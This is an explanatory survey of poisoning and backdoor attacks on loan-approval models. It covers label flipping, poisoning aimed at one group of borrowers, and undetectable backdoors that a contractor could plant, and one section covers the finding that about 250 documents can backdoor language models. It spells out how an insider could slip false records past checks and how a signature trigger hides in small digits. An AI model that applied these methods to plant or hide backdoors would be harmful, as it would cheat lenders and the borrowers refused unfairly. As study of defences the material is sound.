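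Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose their own defence, BayesClean, which calculates a band of uncertainty around the model's predictions and drops records outside it. False records that disagree with the honest ones widen the band, so the method is less likely to throw out honest records. It also doesn't require anyone to guess the number of false records beforehand. BayesClean beat most other defences when false records made up more than 20 to 30% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify such high shares with the example of networks of identical sensors, where one security flaw lets an attacker take over many devices with little extra effort. An outsider who has to take out loans one at a time doesn't have this advantage, though someone who controls a data feed might.

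A small set of trusted records may be a more practical defence for a lender. DUTI, an older method that checks training data against such a set, also did well in most of these tests. A lender could build the set from loans whose payments its staff have checked against bank statements.

### Why refitting may not repair the model

Whether new loans eventually outweigh the false ones in a pricing model depends on where the new labels come from. In the small example, the lender now charges 6 + x. If it makes five more loans at those prices, one at each level of risk, and then discovers and deletes the false loan, the refitted line is 5.5 + 1.5x, halfway between the honest prices and the poisoned ones. The lender has recorded its mistaken prices as true labels, and deleting the false loan doesn't remove them.

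The problem is different for a model that approves or refuses applicants, because the lender gets no repayment records from people it refuses. In the earlier example of 1,000 past borrowers like Ana, 19 false defaults lift the group's default rate to 10.01%, and the lender refuses everyone like her. Twelve more accurately recorded loans to such people, with one default among them, would bring the rate down to 9.99%. But the lender never makes those loans, so the rate stays at 10.01% each time the model is refitted, until the old records drop out of the training data.

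Poisoning that makes the lender too generous tends to correct itself, because the real defaults that follow push the estimate back up.

The harm from the missing records depends on the model. A formula with a few weights can partly recover, because it applies what it learns from approved borrowers to people it has been refusing. A model that makes separate estimates for separate groups gets no new information about a group it always refuses. The lender could approve a random sample of applicants just above the cut-off and see whether they repay, accepting some extra defaults.

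### Borrowers who poison a model to correct it

Borrowers can also supply the missing evidence themselves. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) simulated volunteers who take out and repay loans to change a bank's model. The title stands for "protective optimization technologies", tools that let people outside a system counter the harm it does to them. Mathematically, this is the same two-level problem with the goal reversed, because the volunteers choose the loans that minimize the refitted model's error for the people they want to help.

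The simulation used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, 70% of which ended in repayment. Kulynych and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, the type of formula that scored Ana, to 800 of them. The volunteers wanted to help applicants with little money in the bank whom the model refused, even though the records show that they repaid. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, cut these mistaken refusals by nine. The reduction was seven when other people's new loans also entered the data before the refit.

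As a side effect, the bank approved more people who would default. The number jumped with the seventh added loan, when the additions began to change how much weight the model gave to a loan's purpose. Kulynych and colleagues are also unsure that the people they helped would be better off, because easier credit for poorer borrowers is often expensive.

Two of the experiment's assumptions gave the volunteers advantages that real borrowers would lack. The volunteers had access to the bank's training data and could test the effect of each extra loan on a refitted model. They also knew which refusals were mistaken because the dataset, unlike a real bank's data, records an outcome for everyone.

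The bank's current model also had to accept every loan the volunteers applied for. This condition is realistic, and it matters because it excludes people like Ana, whom the bank won't lend to. They need volunteers who resemble them closely enough to affect their scores but whom the bank still approves.

These volunteers really do repay their loans, so every label they add is true. A hostile group could use the same method but default on purpose. TRIM might drop some of those loans as bad fits, but the records would pass an accuracy check.

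### One false record in a tree-based model

Many lenders now use models built from decision trees. A tree sorts borrowers with a series of questions, such as whether someone uses more than 30% of their credit limit, and bases its prediction on past borrowers with the same answers. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees by majority vote. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

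Random forests are fairly robust to random errors in credit data. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) swapped 30% of the labels in a public credit dataset and measured each model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more defaulters and wrongly flags fewer people who repay. The random forest fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while logistic regression fell from 0.79 to 0.56 and lost most of its lead over the forest. In tests on images, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise found that a forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy with up to 20% of labels wrong, while linear models got clearly worse.

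Results on other data are less reassuring. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels, and gradient boosting held up better. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) found a similar decline for a single forest and reduced it by combining several forests. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kure and colleagues on insurance claims, in which randomly flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. If fraud is rare, a small share of all labels can be a large share of the fraud labels. The same would apply to a lender with few defaults.

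An attacker can also target specific records instead of flipping labels at random. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested a simple targeted attack. He took a record that a model classified correctly, added one exact copy with the wrong label to the training data, and retrained the model. Across 30 datasets, with at most 2,400 training records each, this reversed 98.7% of the random forest's predictions for the targeted records. The figure was 52% for CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and 1.8% for logistic regression.

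The forest tolerates random errors well, but it is the easiest of the three models to turn against a chosen person, probably because of how it trains. Each tree normally trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of containing any given record. With default settings, a tree keeps splitting its sample until each final group contains only one kind of outcome. A tree trained on the false copy of Ana's record therefore puts it in a group of its own, marked "defaulted", and puts Ana in the same group when she applies. About 63% of the trees then vote against her. Logistic regression has only a few weights, and one record among 2,400 hardly changes them.

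This attack should be harder against a real lender. A lender can require each final group to contain, say, 50 past borrowers, so that one false record can't determine the result, and Alparslan notes that more restricted models might be harder to poison. The attacker also has to know Ana's features and add the copy to the training data before the lender retrains the model. Someone with that much access could probably falsify her credit file instead.

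Alparslan mainly studies tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that reads a table of past cases at the moment of prediction, so there is no wait for retraining on the lender's data. One false copy reversed 53% of predictions in one such model and 65% in another, and three copies reversed almost all. On a dataset called "credit", one copy reversed only 3% and 15% of predictions, but three copies reversed 90% and 73%. The AUC for all other records changed by at most 0.001 on average, too little for a lender to notice.

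If the model reads a live table, an employee who records loan outcomes could add three copies of their own application marked "repaid", get the loan, and delete the copies. In the experiment, searching for exact duplicates of an application before each decision caught every false copy but also flagged about 2% of ordinary cases. A copy with one figure slightly changed would get past this check.

### Why 250 documents are not 250 loans

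Much of the recent worry about poisoning comes from research on language models. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using proportionally more text for the larger ones. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data.

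In a linear loan model, the attack's effect still depends on the percentage of loans that are false, because every honest loan helps set the same two numbers and so weakens the attack. In the small example, one false loan among five honest ones raised the safest borrower's rate from 5% to 6%. With 500 honest loans in the same pattern, one false loan raises the rate only to 5.02%, and the attacker needs 100 false loans to raise it to 6%.

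A backdoor in a language model largely avoids this competition. Its trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so extra clean documents do little to contradict it, and a model with billions of parameters can easily store the association. A random forest is a closer parallel, because one record can decide the prediction for one borrower. But none of Alparslan's training sets had more than 2,400 records, so his experiment doesn't show whether the number of false copies needed stays constant as a loan table grows to millions of records.

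The attacker's task is also different. Anyone can put 250 documents on the web and hope a developer collects them. To put 250 false loans into a lender's training data, an attacker has to get 250 applications approved or gain access to the lender's records.

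## Poisoning aimed at one group of borrowers

The fewer loans a lender has made to a group, the fewer false loan records an attacker needs to change the lender's estimate for that group. In the example with 1,000 past borrowers like Ana, 83 of whom had defaulted, it took 19 false defaults to raise the default rate to 10.01% and get everyone like her refused. With only 100 such borrowers and 8 defaults, three false defaults would have raised the rate to 10.7%, above the cut-off. An attacker who wants to hurt women, immigrants or the residents of one district can therefore leave most of the data alone, and the model will still work for nearly everyone else.

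### How overall accuracy hides the harm

Researchers mostly measure this kind of harm as a gap between groups. The *approval gap* is the difference between the lender's approval rate for the group and its approval rate for everyone else. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires this gap to be zero. The *repayer gap* is the same difference among only the people who would repay, and equal opportunity requires it to be zero. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Its gap is the larger of the differences among repayers and among defaulters.

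Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 1,000 of them belong to the targeted group. 90% of applicants would repay, both inside and outside the group. The model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default. An attack then makes it refuse 150 more group members who would have repaid.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all applicants | 88.0% | 86.5% |
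| Approved, group | 84% | 69% |
| Approved, everyone else | 84% | 84% |
| Approved among those who would repay, group | 90% | 73% |
| Approved among those who would repay, everyone else | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, and a real lender wouldn't see that drop, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It sees only the default rate on the loans it made, which rises from 3.57% to 3.64%.

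The new approval rates would also pass the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a common rule of thumb cited in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020). Under this rule, one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's, and here the ratio is 82%.

### An attack on a naive Bayes model

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, worked out what false records an attacker would need to turn a naive Bayes classifier against a group. This simple model calculates a score for each outcome and predicts the outcome with the higher score. For an applicant from group g with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the score for repayment is

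P(repaid) × P(g | repaid) × P(x₁ | repaid) × P(x₂ | repaid) × …

P(repaid) is the share of past loans that borrowers repaid, and P(g | repaid) is the share of repaid loans that went to members of g. The remaining factors are the corresponding shares for the applicant's other features. The score for default has the same form.

In this example, a model learns from 1,000 past loans, 100 of them to members of the group. The repayment rate is 80% both inside and outside the group. The model scores each outcome by multiplying its share of all loans by the group's share of loans with that outcome. For a group member whose other features are equally common among good and bad loans, the score is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for repayment and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for default, so the model approves the loan. An attacker then adds 100 false records of group members who defaulted, which raises the group's share of defaulted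 loans from 10% to 40%. The repayment score is now 0.073 and the default score 0.109, so the model refuses the loan. For similar applicants outside the group, the repayment score is still four times the default score.

Chan and Tong's full attack also adds false records of people outside the group, all marked with the good outcome. The attacker makes good and bad outcomes equally common in the poisoned data, which cancels the first factor. Filling in the other features at random makes them equally common under both outcomes, so they cancel too. That leaves the group factor, which gets stronger with every false record. Chan and Tong prove that, with enough false records, the model refuses everyone in the group and approves everyone outside it. Both gaps then reach the maximum of 100 points.

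The proof puts no limit on how many false records the attack might need, so the paper tests an attack designed to use fewer. The attacker trains a stand-in for the lender's model and looks for real people whose predictions don't fit the pattern the attacker wants, such as members of the targeted group whom the stand-in still approves. The attacker copies their records, changes the outcome, adds the copies to the data, retrains the stand-in and repeats. Only the outcome is changed, so each false record still describes a plausible borrower. The procedure needs only the stand-in's predictions, so it also works on decision trees, which the usual step-by-step optimisation of false records can't handle directly.

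### Results on credit data and elsewhere

Chan and Tong tested the attack on three datasets, grouping people by gender. Only one concerns credit. It contains 1,000 German loan applications, and Kulynych and colleagues also used it. Chan and Tong used 800 of its records for training. The other datasets are COMPAS, a set of US criminal records for predicting who will reoffend, and a survey for predicting drug use. The table shows the changes on the German data, in percentage points, when the attacker adds one false record for every real one.

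| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +27.3 | +45.3 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 | +63.7 | +76.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +15.2 | +32.4 |

A nearest-neighbours model copies the outcome of the most similar past borrowers. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points, and the gap in favourable predictions grew by between 11 and 79 points.

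These effects are very large, but any lender would notice the attack, because the model loses 20 points of accuracy. Half the training data in these results is false, whereas Chan and Tong describe the attack as using a small fraction of false data and preserving the model's general performance. They also tested smaller shares of false data and found that their attack usually still widened the gaps more than older attacks did.

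It is unclear which group the attack hurt in the German data. Only 30% of the records have the outcome that Chan and Tong treat as favourable, which is also the share of bad loans in the dataset. If they coded bad loans as favourable, the attack pushed the smaller group, probably the women, towards refusal. The gaps are the same size either way.

The attacker in these tests had the training data, and the model used gender as a feature. Chan and Tong did not test any defences or a stand-in model of a different type from the lender's.

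### Earlier attacks

Solans and colleagues had shown five years earlier, using artificial data and COMPAS, that an attacker could widen gaps between groups without much effect on accuracy. They designed their false records against logistic regression and then tried them on other models. The records worked well against naive Bayes and support vector machines but less well against decision trees and random forests. This suggests that lenders that use trees may be less at risk, though Chan and Tong's results weaken that conclusion for a single tree. Chan and Tong didn't test forests or gradient boosting.

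Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) used the German credit data in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. In their "anchoring" attack, the attacker picks the record of a real member of the disadvantaged group who had a good outcome and adds near-copies marked bad, then does the reverse for the advantaged group. They also found that an attack designed to reduce accuracy has little effect on fairness, so a lender can't assume that a defence against attacks on accuracy also protects against attacks on fairness.

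When Chan and Tong reran the anchoring attack on the German data, one version widened logistic regression's approval gap by 37 points and lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points. Their own attack widened the gap twice as much but lowered accuracy by 23.5 points, so a lender could more easily notice it. Against the decision tree and nearest neighbours, the same version of the anchoring attack narrowed the approval gap instead.

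### Which groups are easiest to target

An attacker can also target a narrower group than women, defined by a combination of characteristics. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a small neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. To the training data they added false records that matched a chosen group but had the wrong income label. With two false records for each real one in the group, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Each group in this test had at most 100 real records, so this ratio required no more than 200 false ones.

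The attack was usually even more effective when a clustering program chose the groups. In the worst case on the census data, the error rate rose by 67 percentage points for people the program had grouped because their records were similar. Such a group may have no name and may not be mentioned in any anti-discrimination law.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, used the same census data to study why some groups are easier to attack. They attacked 2,736 groups of lower earners and counted the false records needed to make a linear model misjudge at least half of each group. That number depended little on the group's size and mainly on how many mistakes the model would have to make about other people to get the group wrong. If the model can misjudge the group and still fit everyone else, few honest records counteract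 the false ones.

The number of false records an attack needs is hard to guess from a description of the targeted group. Attacking female clerical workers listed as "unmarried" required false records equal to 2% of the training data, or about 310. Attacking those listed as "not in family" required 7%, or about 1,100, although the two groups were of similar size and the model trained on clean data classified both perfectly. A lender would have to run trial attacks on its own data to learn which of its borrowers are exposed.

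### How a fairness rule can help the attacker

Some lenders may want to train a model under a fairness constraint, a rule that keeps the gap between groups below a set limit. An attacker can exploit such a rule. Suppose the past data contain 5,000 good borrowers in a large group and 50 in a small one, and the rule requires that the share of good borrowers wrongly refused be the same in both. The attacker adds 50 records to the small group, all with terrible credit histories and all marked "repaid". An ordinary model would refuse people with such histories, and getting those 50 records wrong would barely reduce its accuracy. Under the constraint, refusing them counts as refusing half of the small group's 100 recorded good borrowers, so the model must either refuse 2,500 good borrowers in the large group or start approving people with terrible histories.

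Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found this effect in experiments with logistic regression and equalised odds. Their most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest group with the rarest outcome. It worked even when the attacker could add only real records with true labels and merely chose which ones. With one added record for every ten clean ones, the equalised-odds gap on new cases in the COMPAS data changed as follows:

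| Model | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 21 points | 26 points |
| Training gap held to 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| Training gap held to zero | 7 points | 53 points |

The constrained models were less fair than the model with no constraint and lost more accuracy. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the type of model and the constraint. Chang and colleagues had also removed the hardest-to-classify records from the clean data. A second test, on census data, showed the same pattern, but neither test used loan data.

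*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks in which the attacker chooses whether to damage mainly accuracy or fairness. In a COMPAS model whose fairness gap was limited to 10 points during training, an attack on fairness doubled the gap on new cases to 20 points and lowered accuracy from 95% to 91%. An attack mainly on accuracy lowered it to 79% but narrowed the gap to 5.5 points, so someone who monitored only the gap would have thought the model had improved.

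A theoretical result also counts against these constraints. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that, even with unlimited data, no learning method can guarantee the best available combination of accuracy and fairness once an attacker controls part of the data. The unavoidable unfairness grows as the smaller group's share of the data shrinks.

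Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a formula that shows why size matters here. If an attacker controls a share a of the data and the group makes up a share r of the honest data, the group's measured approval rate can move by up to

a / ((1 − a)r + a)

When a is 1%, that is 2 points for a group that makes up half the data, 9 points for one that makes up a tenth and 50 points for one that makes up a hundredth. Rose and colleagues' finding that group size predicts little is consistent with this, because their models had no fairness constraint.

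Blum and colleagues are more optimistic than Konstantinov and Lampert because they allow the model to make some decisions at random. The model ignores the features of a fixed share of applicants and approves them with a set probability. This smooths out the sudden jumps that the attacker exploits. Under equal approval rates, the loss of accuracy then stays proportional to the attacker's share of the data, as it would without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, it can grow with the square root of that share, so 1% of false data might lower accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Under equalised odds, the standard Chang and colleagues tested, even a small share of false records still greatly reduces accuracy on some data, whatever method the lender uses.

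The remedy would be awkward for a lender, which would have to tell some applicants that it had refused them by lottery and apply different rules to different groups. But giving up fairness constraints altogether seems a poor response to these results, because the unconstrained model in Chang and colleagues' experiment had a gap of 21 points even without an attacker.

### What a lender can check

Approval rates by group are the easiest thing to monitor. In a month with 100 applicants from the group, an approval rate of 84% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a fall to 69% is easy to detect. With only 20 applicants, the standard error is 8 points, and a lender that monitors dozens of small groups will see falls of 15 points by chance.

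An attacker could also keep the approval rate steady. Suppose the poisoned model refuses 60 more group members who would repay and approves 60 more who would default. The group's approval rate stays at 84%, but the share of its would-be repayers who get loans drops from 90% to 83%. The lender can monitor defaults instead of the approval rate, since they rise from 3.6% to 10.7% of the group's loans. If the attack only adds refusals, the lender can't measure the repayer gap without approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

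A second check is to run this month's applications through a model trained on older data and compare the decisions. In the example, this would reveal 150 people in one group whom the old model would approve and the new one refuses. The check works only if the old data are clean, and an attacker who adds a little poisoned data at each refit can keep the difference small in every comparison. A recession that hits one district would also look like an attack. Researchers don't seem to have tested this check against attacks on fairness.

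Filters that throw out odd-looking records, such as TRIM, are unreliable against poisoning aimed at one group. Jagielski and colleagues tried TRIM on a model that classified faces, with two false records for each real one in the group. It removed the damage completely in one group, but in another the damage was slightly greater than with no defence. They also proved that no automatic defence can always protect a model that decides group by group. If 20 records show people of a certain kind repaying and 21 show them defaulting, nothing in the data reveals which set is false.

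A lender can limit how much data any one source supplies without having to judge individual records, but the limit has to apply within each group. Suppose no broker may supply more than 5% of a lender's 10,000 training records. A broker could still supply 500 records about a single group, which would be half the total if that group has 1,000 records. Even a limit of 5% within the group may be too loose. If the honest default rate is 8.3%, 50 false defaults among the 1,000 records raise it to 12.9%, over the 10% cut-off. With a limit of 1%, the rate rises only to 9.2%.

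The same problem arises in federated learning, where several lenders train a shared model by pooling updates to it instead of loan records. The usual protection discards or gives less weight to updates that differ too much from the others. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker who targets fairness can send updates that look normal in size and leave accuracy intact. It proposes weighting each contributor by a fairness score instead, but calculating that score requires knowing who belongs to which group.

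### When the lender doesn't know who is in the group

Many lenders don't know which group a borrower belongs to. In the United States, for example, they generally may not ask about an applicant's race or sex unless the loan is a mortgage. Such rules exist to stop lenders from discriminating, but they also make it harder to notice when an attacker has made the model discriminate.

Leaving group membership out of the model doesn't reliably protect the group. The face classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked received only pixels, not age or ethnicity, yet the attack cut its accuracy from 100% to 60% for one group defined by those two characteristics. A credit model can similarly use an address or occupation that is common in the group. The attacker needs group labels only for the false records, and can make up those labels.

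A lender could estimate who belongs to the group from surnames and addresses, but its mistakes would make the approval gap look smaller. If 700 of the 1,000 applicants it labels as members really are, the 15-point gap in the example looks like 10 points. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking the model on a diverse set of records that people have carefully annotated. A lender could build such a set from volunteers who state their own race and sex, but it would still have to guess which groups an attacker might choose.

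A lender that compares an old model with a new one can start with the people whose decisions changed and look for what they have in common. If most of the newly refused applicants live in the same few streets or do the same job, the lender can trace the training records that resemble theirs and check whether those loans really defaulted. The lender doesn't need a list of protected groups to do this, and it may find a group that nobody had thought to monitor.

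## A hidden backdoor in a loan model trained by a contractor

A contractor that trains a lender's model has far more power over the model than someone who slips false loan records into the training data. The contractor picks the training program, supplies its random numbers and delivers the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a contractor with this control can plant a backdoor that no feasible test can find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

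In one published example, a bank outsources its loan classifier to a contractor. The model reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. It does well when the bank tests it on past loans that the contractor never saw. The contractor then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

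The lender loses money if the buyers default. Refitting the model on their loans can also hurt honest applicants who resemble them, as it can after insiders clean credit records. A contractor could also target a specific person. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority whose contractor builds a secret blacklist into the model that selects people for audits. A loan model with such a list could refuse Ana even if nothing was wrong with her credit file, the training data or the cut-off.

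### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any application slightly so that the model gives the opposite result or, in a stronger version, whichever result the contractor wants. The change must stay within a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of altered entries.

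The definition of undetectability compares this training procedure with an honest one. An inspector receives a model trained by one of the two procedures and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise an inspector could identify it by measuring its accuracy.

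The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector is allowed to see. Under black-box undetectability, the inspector can submit any applications and see the results but can't look inside the model, and can't tell whether it has a backdoor. Under white-box undetectability, the inspector can't tell even with access to every weight and the training data.

### A signature in the small digits

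In a crude backdoor, the contractor sorts the figures on the application form into 20 groups and secretly chooses, for each group, whether the last digits should add up to an odd or an even number. If all 20 groups match, the model approves the loan regardless of everything else. About one in a million ordinary applications matches by chance, but the contractor can make any application match by changing at most 20 digits. However, anyone who reads the program learns the pattern and can use it too.

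Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues replace the pattern with a digital signature, a number that proves who wrote a message. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. With the verification key anyone can check a signature, but only the signing key can produce one. The contractor treats an application as three parts: w, the information that matters; y, one digit that encodes the result the contractor wants; and s, the insignificant digits. The model then works like this:

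if s is a valid signature of w and y, output y; otherwise, output the honest model's result

If Ben buys the service, the contractor sets y to "approve", signs his application and tells him which small digits to write. The signature depends on the rest of his form, so the digits work only for Ben and he can't resell them. Someone who collected thousands of such applications still couldn't make a new one. The paper's term for this is non-replicability.

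Tests on held-out loans don't reveal the backdoor because real applicants don't write valid signatures by accident. If the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 2^128, a test on a million loans has about a 3 in 10^33 chance of including one. Cleverer tests don't help either, because the lender would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. The backdoor that reacts to a request for exactly 7,413 dollars is much easier to find, because a lender could try every amount.

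The verification key and the checking routine are both in the model, and a programmer who read the code would wonder why a loan model verifies signatures. She couldn't work out a single trigger from them, but she could delete the routine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the routine. They show that a neural network only four layers deep can check certain signatures, so the routine could look like part of a normal network, but they have no proof that an inspector would miss it.

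The lender also cannot rely on further training with its own loans to remove the backdoor. Such training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and adjusting the signature check makes no difference on applications without a signature. The contractor can even make a whole network resist further training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one vote, so the result stays the same and training leaves the weights unchanged. However, a lender might well get suspicious if further training has no effect on the model.

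The signature also has to fit in the applicant's data. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. An application form with 20 figures, each with two digits that don't matter, has room for only 40. A model that reads an applicant's raw bank transactions is a better target because the cents in 500 payments provide 1,000 digits, although the applicant would have to plan those payments in advance.

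In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues tested backdoors in three types of neural network, using public datasets of bank customers' transactions. They replaced clean models with poisoned ones meant to behave the same on ordinary customers. One version added a component to recognise the trigger, and another changed the model's weights. Like most backdoor research of the time, the work was experimental and did not prove that the backdoors were undetectable.

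### Tampering only with the random numbers

The other main backdoor in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' paper survives a full inspection. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which builds a network with one hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer gets a list of random weights g_i and a random shift b_i, which nobody trains. Training sets only the final weights w_i. For an applicant with features x, the model computes

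w_1 cos(2π(g_1·x + b_1)) + w_2 cos(2π(g_2·x + b_2)) + …

and approves if the total is positive. Here g_i·x means multiplying each feature by its random weight and adding up the results.

A cosine repeats after a whole turn and changes sign after half a turn. The contractor first chooses a secret list of changes, k, and then draws the random weights so that g_i·k is very close to a whole number plus a half for every unit. Adding k to an application therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half. For example, a shift of 2.5 turns changes cos(2π × 0.1), which is 0.81, to cos(2π × 2.6), which is −0.81. Every unit changes sign, so the total does too. If Ben's total was −0.6, it is now 0.6 and he gets the loan.

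The contractor's false weights have to look random. Honest weights form a round cloud when plotted. The false weights form thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, so researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes", but they look normal in every other direction. Someone who knew k would see the layers at once, but with many features there are too many directions to try. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that telling the two clouds apart is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that at least one of two standard lattice problems is infeasible even for a quantum computer. If so, an inspector with all the weights and all the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

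The contractor can run exactly the training program that the lender asked for, on exactly the lender's data. Only the random numbers are false.

This proof covers few of the models that lenders use. It requires a hidden layer that keeps its random weights. Most neural networks train every layer, and decision trees and simple formulas have no hidden layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer networks with a different type of unit, based on a different assumption, but not for deeper networks. They also assume that no applicant's total is extremely close to zero.

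Unlike a signature, this key is easy to steal, because every customer adds the same k. A customer who subtracts the original application from the altered one has the key and can sell it. A lender that keeps refused applications could do the same subtraction when someone reapplies. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a further weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the contractor's, so Ben might not need the contractor.

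The construction had existed only in theory for four years when Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their model had 64 features and 1,200 hidden units, and the key changed 10 of the features. The model classified 68.8% of cases correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 87% of decisions at first and at least 99.8% after they placed the layers more precisely. A random false key reversed about half, which is no better than chance. Six statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor.

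Six failed tests are much weaker evidence than a proof, and Collins and colleagues say that nobody has shown the lattice problem to be hard at the sizes they tried. The change to the application is also not small at these sizes. Their key has length 2√10, so it typically moves each of the ten features by about 2 units. If one unit is a standard deviation, an applicant would have to go from a typical income to one in the top few percent. The mathematical guarantee is that the change is small compared with applications that have a great many features.

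### Extending the result to modern networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) also starts with a bank that hires a consultancy to predict defaults. The paper achieves white-box undetectability for neural networks in general by assuming that honest contractors scramble their models before delivery to protect trade secrets and training data. The scrambling method is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two equally long programs give the same output on every input, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

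The backdoor designed by Kalavasis and colleagues opens when part of the application is a secret seed. The model doesn't contain the seed, only a number twice as long that a public function computes from it. If that number were replaced with a truly random one, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the backdoor could never open and the program would behave exactly like the honest one. Once these two programs are scrambled, an inspector can't tell them apart. If the function is secure, the inspector also can't tell whether the stored number is random or comes from a seed, and therefore can't tell the backdoored model from the honest one. The design also includes a signature so that customers can't copy each other's triggers.

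They describe the construction as purely theoretical, and the scrambling is far too slow for real use. A lender can also easily protect itself by refusing any model it can't read. It needs to read the model anyway to give applicants accurate reasons for its decisions.

Two papers from May 2026 attack networks that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint secret pattern to the weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. They prove that no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from the clean model with the same kind of noise added.

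That comparison is the weak point. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that normal training doesn't produce a network with added noise. A lender that knows honest contractors don't add noise could reject the model for its noise without finding the pattern. Eggen and colleagues' own method adds no noise and amplifies a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. None of five common defences removed the resulting backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, but they don't prove it.

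Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a different kind of backdoor can be hidden in deeper networks, however much computing power the inspector has. It lets the contractor change an input greatly while barely changing the output, so an approved applicant could submit very different figures and still be approved. The proof requires the first layer to be random, stay fixed and compress the data heavily.

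Neither of the May papers used loan data. A trigger can slightly change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph without anyone noticing, but few loan applications have that many values in which to hide one.

### Why a backdoor planted through data is easier to reconstruct

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender can work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. To do this, the defender needs the full model and as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled as a trigger or not.

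The proof is that the attacker's training run itself learns the rule from examples, since it takes labelled examples and produces a model that reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with the same number of similar examples can repeat the run and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, as the rule for valid signatures should be, the attacker's training run can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

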